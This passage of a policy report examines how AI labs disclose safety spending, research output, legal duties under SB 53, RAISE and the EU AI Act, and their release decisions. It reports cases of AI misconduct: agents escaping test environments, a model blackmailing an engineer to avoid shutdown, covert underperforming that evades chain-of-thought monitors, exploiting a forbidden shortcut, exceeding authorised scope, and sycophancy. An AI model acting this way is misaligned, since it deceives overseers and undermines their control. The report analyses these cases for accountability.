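Reports disagree more about a second figure, 12%. Mint and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* report it as the share of computing power for AI-driven research and development that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven work used 12% of all computing power for research and development. If so, the figure doesn't measure safety work. Bloomberg's Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources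 went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, and Scripps News gave a similar account.

The reading in Mint and Globes is probably correct, because it would also explain Ghaffary's range. But "safety monitoring" seems the wrong name for a category that includes alignment and interpretability research, and "computing resources" is too broad a base.

Anthropic separately reported on its monitoring of AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Mint reports that an automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. These numbers give some idea of how much human attention the agents get, which a share of computing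 power can't show.

A single week's figures also can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would help, and to let embedded assessors monitor them. Until those assessors report, the public has only the company's own count. Staffing figures are much vaguer. Anthropic says hundreds of its people work to safeguard against the risks of AI, but an outsider would need the company's total headcount and a breakdown by problem to learn much about its priorities.

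In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide computing power between uses such as AI development, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. His main aim is to make it possible to slow AI development, since a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. He describes his confidence in the argument as medium. The audits would also help people who only want to know a lab's priorities. They could have settled whether OpenAI's superalignment team got the 20% of computing power it was promised, if there had been agreement on what the 20% was a share of.

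Auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest a standard definition of work that makes models more capable. They expect companies to relabel projects if a limit gives them a reason to, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as something else. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. Under this rule, the share of a lab's work that counts as safety might well be lower than the lab's own honest estimate.

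### Counting papers

Researchers who can't see a lab's budget have looked at its publications instead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an early attempt in September 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched company websites and a preprint server for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them by hand into 11 categories, using a language model to check the results.

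Thirty-one papers, or 39%, were about training models with human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine about testing for dangerous capabilities. One was about deliberately creating small examples of misaligned models to study. The researchers found none specifically on the safety of several AI systems interacting, and none on controlling models that might already be misaligned. With so few papers, a handful of omissions can change the results considerably, and an earlier version of the study missed some relevant papers because of a coding error.

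In their 2024 study, Delaney and colleagues also considered why companies might favour some subjects, looking at whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so its first place doesn't show that the labs thought it addressed the most serious problem. The researchers expected companies to have little incentive to study small examples of misalignment, interacting AI systems or designs that are safe from the start, and thought progress on these might be slow unless governments, philanthropists or academics stepped in.

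In a later and much larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 1,178, 383 came from the companies. They then divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

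A study of company and university papers found that the companies concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, and left most research on bias to the universities. A keyword search of titles and abstracts for risks in actual use, including misinformation, persuasion, factual errors, and medical and financial uses, matched only 67 company papers (4%), compared with 217 university papers (6%). Six of the company papers covered behavioural subjects such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

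The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, and only 16% of that output concerned safety and reliability, so the figure sounds worse than it is. The difference between 4% and 6% is also fairly small. The gap on particular subjects is more striking. The companies produced eight papers on misinformation and the universities produced 53. At the usual ratio between them, the companies would have produced over 20.

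Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks. Paper counts can't show how much each contributes. The counts also cover the labs unevenly. After the adjustment for authorship, Google DeepMind had 969 papers, OpenAI and Meta had 64 each, and Anthropic had 62. The researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, and they didn't include xAI.

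The most serious problem is that nobody can count unpublished work. Companies may keep safety research private because it would help competitors or show attackers how to get around protections, or because writing a paper takes time. These reasons apply more to some subjects than others. Delaney and colleagues note in the 2024 study that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer kept private. A lab that spent equally on the two could therefore appear to favour interpretability.

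Publication habits can also change while the research stays the same. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024, and mention reports that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons. They also excluded system cards, so if a lab tested every new model for persuasion but reported the results only in those cards, the study would not have counted that work.

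Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, the category that includes Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. Much of that work probably began after their study ended in July 2024. But Anthropic could have built the whole system without writing a paper, and a count of papers would still have missed it.

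## What does the law require labs to publish, and who can enforce it?

Labs publish research agendas and roadmaps voluntarily, but they now also have some legal duties. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable models sold there. The three state laws require large labs to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. None of these state laws requires a lab to disclose how it divides its safety staff or computing power, or why it judged a particular model ready for release. The EU's rules call for the reasons for going ahead with a model, but the lab gives them in full only to the regulator.

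### Which labs, and which dangers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of California's statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

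New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies both of California's thresholds. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also closely follows the other two states' definitions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

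California and New York define catastrophic risk narrowly. The developer's model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Mass persuasion, biased decisions and unhealthy attachment to chatbots mostly fall outside this definition. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies published little on these subjects, and the state laws give them no new reason to publish more.

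The EU's AI Act applies more widely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. A company can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission received in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that summer, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The chapter's signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This is probably why OpenAI covers manipulation in the document it wrote for California and the EU but not on the main list in its own Preparedness Framework.

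### What labs must publish

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company sets risk thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively in-house. New York's RAISE Act has the same list with slightly stricter wording. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. It won't be clear whether the difference matters until RAISE takes effect.

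Both states also require frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card, so a lab that already publishes thorough cards may have little to add.

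SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a launch to a handful of customers counts unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. On a plain reading, OpenAI's security-flaw model and Anthropic's Mythos Preview therefore both needed a transparency report, even though few people could use them. The report would have to mention general restrictions on use, but not how the company chose the customers. A lab that delays or shelves a model doesn't have to publish a report on it, because only deployment triggers the duty.

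The EU requires less publication about safety. Signatories to the Code publish summaries of their framework and of their report on each model only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They send the full versions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

### What only governments see

For models in internal use, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months. A lab can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. In New York, the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, must agree to a different schedule. In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). California and New York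 keep these summaries confidential and exempt internal-use assessments from public-records requests.

A quarterly summary may also come too late to be much use. When a lab uses a model in-house for only a few weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the state could easily receive its first summary after those weeks are over. Neither statute sets a minimum test that a model must pass before staff start using it. The lab describes its own method and then sends a summary of whatever assessment it carries out.

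It is less clear how far the EU rules apply to models that a company uses only in-house. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the market. One of its recitals exempts some purely internal uses, but the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Code calls for signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, which would include the period before release.

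Labs must also report serious incidents to government. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it did. Both states allow only 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

These deadlines matter less than the definition of a "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. No one has reported that the Hugging Face breach hurt anyone or caused close to $1 billion of damage. It would therefore count only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. The EU Code's list of incidents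 is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody.

The public will get annual summaries of the incident reports. California's first can appear from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, but both states must anonymise and aggregate the information. A reader might learn that there were four incidents in a year but not which labs had them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
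|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; Commission's power to fine from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Over 10^26 operations; extra duties for large developers | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
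| Public | Framework; transparency report at release | Same | Framework; transparency report; some audit results | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
| Government only | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on the lab's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Regular summaries | Code covers the model's whole life; reach of the Act disputed |
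| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate cap for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

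The penalties differ enormously. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum would be €600 million.

### Do these laws require reasons?

The state laws require labs to publish almost nothing about their safety priorities. A framework shows which catastrophic risks a lab tests for and how it handles them, but a lab can comply without publishing its budget, headcount or share of computing power for safety. The EU Code goes a little further. Its signatories promise that the people responsible for managing systemic risk will have enough staff, money and computing power, but they don't have to publish the amounts.

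The law requires labs to give public reasons for something close to a priority in one case. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A lab that stopped testing for cyberattacks, for example, would have to explain why. The duty probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, even if SB 53 had been in force, because the statute defines a framework as covering only catastrophic risks. The duty also applies only to changes, so a lab that has never studied a danger doesn't have to say why.

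SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which can indirectly cover what a lab says about its priorities. If a lab announced that 20% of its computing power went to research on controlling its models when the true figure was 2%, California could seek a penalty, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A promise about the next four years, like the one OpenAI made to its superalignment team, would be harder to prove false. A lab that publishes no figure avoids this risk, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against publishing one.

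For release decisions, the state laws require labs to publish the outcome and a summary of the evidence. Readers can work out the reasons from these when the lab's framework has precise thresholds. For example, if the framework requires certain safeguards for any model above a threshold, and according to the transparency report the model crossed it and has those safeguards, the reason for release is fairly obvious. The reasons are harder to infer when the framework leaves the matter to a committee's judgement. Even with precise thresholds, readers learn what justifies the release but not how the lab actually decided.

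The EU Code goes much further. A signatory's report to the AI Office must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The Code therefore already requires a justification and part of the explanation that Lazar wants from people who exercise power. But these go to the AI Office, and the summaries for the public need only describe the risks and safeguards at a high level.

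### What a regulator can punish

In California, only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53's publication and reporting duties. The grounds are a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act lists the same grounds and explicitly gives private individuals no right to sue. Both statutes' penalty sections apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish the required basic transparency report faces no fine under them.

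The state laws get most of their force from the rule that a lab must follow its own framework. The rule lets a state enforce what was a voluntary promise, though the lab still decides what to promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule in SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as its first at the "High" level for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

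The dispute was almost entirely about what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant, not whether the model was safe to release. A court could interpret that sentence without deferring to OpenAI's reading. But labs learn from disputes like this one, and the easiest way to avoid another is to write a vaguer framework. Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, which similarly makes it harder to treat a missed target as a breach.

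Neither SB 53 nor RAISE lets anyone review whether a release was a good idea. A lab could publish a framework that allows a high level of risk, follow it exactly, report its results honestly and release a dangerous model without breaking either law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act has no such provision. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which had a similar provision.

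RAISE requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that files it and pays its share of the regulator's costs meets the requirements of this part of the law, regardless of how risky its model is.

The European Commission has more power. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers let the Commission judge the substance of a company's safety decisions, although most of its evidence will come from the company.

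### California's suit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November. The caption of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

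The first claim is largely about disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before the breach. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That is close to the framework violations that SB 53 punishes. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so a violation of another statute can support a claim under it.

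The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In this suit, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). But SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties, and California also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. That may be part of why it sued under the older laws.

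In its nuisance claim, California asks a judge to weigh the risk itself, which SB 53 doesn't allow. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the danger careless testing poses to companies, government bodies and ordinary people online outweighs its benefit to society. If the claim succeeds, a court will have reviewed the merits of a lab's conduct during training and testing, when SB 53 requires little more than confidential summaries. But the review would come months after the damage, and a ruling on unsafe testing wouldn't settle when a lab may release a finished model.

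In its complaint, California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these, because a loss of control that causes no death or injury counts as an incident only if it meets another of the statute's definitions. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications. In August or later, 15 states joined to press OpenAI for more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A lawsuit gives California stronger means of getting internal records, including records of deliberation that no statute requires a lab to publish.

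OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed out to the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

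### Trust, but verify

SB 53's reasoning comes largely from the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues, and the statute credits their working group in its opening findings. The approach is often called "trust but verify". Labs know the most about their own models, and nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed safety standards, so the state lets labs choose their methods, makes them publish what they chose, and creates ways to check whether they are telling the truth. Flexible rules can also keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

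SB 53 is much stronger on disclosure than on verification. A lab has to say how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. Verification depends mainly on employees. The statute protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections don't cover an engineer on another team in the same way, or anyone who goes to a newspaper, though other California whistleblower law still applies to both kinds of employee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's final law has neither audits nor whistleblower protections,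 though earlier drafts did.

Illinois tries to fill the gap by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The law also includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026). An auditor might well have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by checking which safeguards OpenAI had in place and how staff had understood the framework before anyone complained. But a compliance audit measures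 a lab against its own framework, so it can't show that the framework was strict enough.

Levi and colleagues, who are business lawyers, have a different complaint, warning that the Illinois law adds to a patchwork of state laws. Judging by their texts, these laws are fairly similar so far, and the most expensive difference is probably the audit that Illinois requires. SB 53 would also not apply where federal law pre-empted it, and California can let labs meet its incident-reporting requirement by complying with an equivalent federal rule.

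Some critics think disclosure doesn't address the main problem, even with audits. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies don't understand their systems well enough to protect the public, and that they "must be stopped." The groups can't sue under SB 53, so they rely on the Unfair Competition Law. That law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which could be a serious obstacle.

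Much of the critics' evidence comes from the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk, including a warning to investors in Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. These disclosures may not have given the critics a legal remedy, because a lab that openly describes a grave danger has met its duty under SB 53 to be honest about it.

New York could require labs to report or publish more without passing another law. RAISE authorises its new office to consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and that power does not rule out requiring labs to give reasons for a release. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers.

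## How well do labs explain decisions to release, delay or shelve a model?

American state laws don't require labs to publish their reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still published long, fairly candid documents about the major models they launched in September 2026. The documents are strongest on why a company placed a model above or below a danger threshold, and weaker on why it accepted risks that no threshold covered. When a lab decides not to release a model, it may not publish a document.

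### From a score to a decision

To explain a release, a lab must connect its test scores to the score that would have worried it, the protections it added as a result, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, looked for these connections in eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi argues that a document with missing connections can still be candid and useful, but it gives readers a summary of the company's judgement that they can only partly trace back to the decision.

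OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows the path well on biology. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, which is its "High" level. It ran four tests and compared the scores with thresholds, most of them based on how well human experts do:

- On virology troubleshooting, Astra scored 56% against a threshold of 31%.
- On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 41% against a threshold of 54%.
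- On questions about practical know-how that rarely gets written down, it scored 63% against a threshold of 80%. But Astra had refused to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI then ran four harder tests for "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. Readers can see which results led to which safeguards, though a critic can dispute any step. For example, OpenAI notes that two of the tests Astra passed may be too easy for current models, and it is considering retiring them.

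### How release documents became normal

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but they could argue about it because OpenAI had given its reason at the time.

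In July 2023 several companies promised the White House to publish reports on all significant new public models. This promise proved fairly loose. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a safety report. The model card came weeks later, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete report once per model family. The same expert worried that this could leave out specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the base model.

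OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that Google may not have technically broken its White House commitments, which arguably didn't require a report on launch day. But for weeks after the launch, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 has since closed much of this gap by specifying when reports are due and what counts as a frontier model.

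Openness can also bring a company bad publicity. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its 120-page system card described a fictional scenario in which the model often chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This led to alarming headlines, and Goldman (2025) worried in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that other companies would respond by disclosing less. The worry is reasonable, although system cards have generally become longer since then.

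### Opus 5.5, Astra and Argon

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company decided | General release on 22 September 2026, with most cybersecurity tasks sent to an older model | Broad release from 3 September, with advanced cyber work limited to approved testers | Access for trusted cyber defenders from 30 September, wider release later |
| Thresholds | Could help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones; no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry; below High for AI self-improvement | Google couldn't rule out several danger thresholds |
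| Evidence | Anthropic's own tests, comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, outside testing | OpenAI's own tests, with some by the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan | 217-page report covering Google's own and outside tests |
| Alternatives or dissent | Chose an extra safety margin while its filters still raise false alarms | None in the launch overview | Held back wide access to strengthen four kinds of safeguard |
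| Who decided | Anthropic; for an earlier model, reportedly its chief executive | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework | Google; a senior executive signed the announcement |

#### Astra and the weaker monitors

The hardest question about Astra concerned monitoring, which OpenAI does partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what this reasoning reveals. In one test, OpenAI told both models to answer some questions about dangerous science wrongly and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

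OpenAI released Astra despite worrying test results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release on the grounds that these results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra behaved better than Sol without such instructions. In one exercise, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut they were forbidden to use. Sol made a substantial effort to exploit the shortcut in 55% of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI also extended a version of its internal misalignment monitoring to outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

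OpenAI gives a real argument here, which readers can challenge. For example, good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can tell it's being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limitations. But OpenAI doesn't say in the overview how much worse monitoring would have had to get before it delayed the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close.

The system card also includes some independent findings from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitors, but hadn't tested whether Astra actually did so. It said it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It would be useful to know whether anyone at OpenAI argued for giving the institute more time.

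OpenAI has kept editing the card since launch and lists the changes by date. On 9 September it expanded the alignment section to stress that a lack of failures in tests doesn't show that a model will be reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in how it had run the tests. Listing corrections by date is a good practice that other labs could copy, but people who read the card on launch day saw a less cautious version.

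#### Opus 5.5 and comparison with older models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases several of its conclusions on comparisons with other models. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 couldn't provide the help needed to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, partly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, similarly relied on comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

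Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves a lot of work, and it makes sense when the new model is barely more capable. But a mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one, and small differences can add up over several releases. A reader who wants the full reasoning has to go back through several documents, some a few hundred pages long, to find the original judgement.

Anthropic gives a clearer standard for AI research. It says Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Five days before the launch, Scripps News reported, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Both statements can be true, since a model can take over many tasks without doubling the overall pace. But the measures behind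 the claim about pace matter a great deal, because a different result would have put the model over a threshold.

Anthropic's summary includes some unflattering results, such as the finding that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated when tested as an agent without the extra protections customers get. The company also explains that it temporarily made its filters stricter because of the model's cyber capabilities. This inconvenienced customers, but it gave more protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's protections) while Anthropic worked on reducing false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and that Anthropic plans to give verified professionals broader access.

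#### Argon's two stages

Google explained its delay before it published its evidence. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and Google first offered it to a group of trusted cyber defenders, without the usual cyber restrictions. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google said it needed to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), its monitoring for misalignment, and the sandboxes that contain the model. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as saying it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

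This explanation for a delay is useful because readers learn what has to change and can later check whether each of the four safeguards improved. Google published its supporting safety report in October, after some customers already had the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach on 13 October.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers many topics, including outside testing and the possibility that the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly in them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating to read, and often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also thought Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its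 users. In the separate 14-page model card, Google reports that the results of its adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". It doesn't give the thresholds, so readers learn the outcome of the decision but very little about how Google reached it.

#### Who signed off

Labs tell readers more about the tests than about the people who weighed the results. In its launch overview for Astra, OpenAI doesn't name anyone who advised on the decision or made it, and doesn't mention any disagreement. Anthropic has sometimes disclosed more about procedure. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the release decision process, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Claude Opus 4.6*: one team evaluates the model, a second criticises the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides.

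Knowing the procedure helped Mowshowitz criticise it. In the second part of his review, he agreed with the release of Opus 4.6 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reliably give the right answer for a later, more dangerous model.

### When the answer is no

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So the public learned of the decision, and a one-line reason for it, from the press. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything like a system card for the model, and SB 53 probably didn't require one.

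Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that the original Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The line doesn't make clear whether GPT-6.1 did worse on similar tests, or whether OpenAI used harder tests or applied a stricter standard. If the newer model did worse, other labs would want to know what in its training might have caused it. If OpenAI had raised its standard, customers might wonder whether the Astra they were already using would meet it. The reports also leave open whether OpenAI's staff could go on using GPT-6.1 in-house.

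Perhaps OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a launch that would have made money. Demanding a long public explanation for every cancelled product could discourage a lab from cancelling one. But a short account of the failed test would have taken little effort, and it's the kind of result that other developers most need to see.

Anthropic was more open about a different kind of decision. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it removed that pledge, and Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic published the new policy along with its main reason, which is roughly that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

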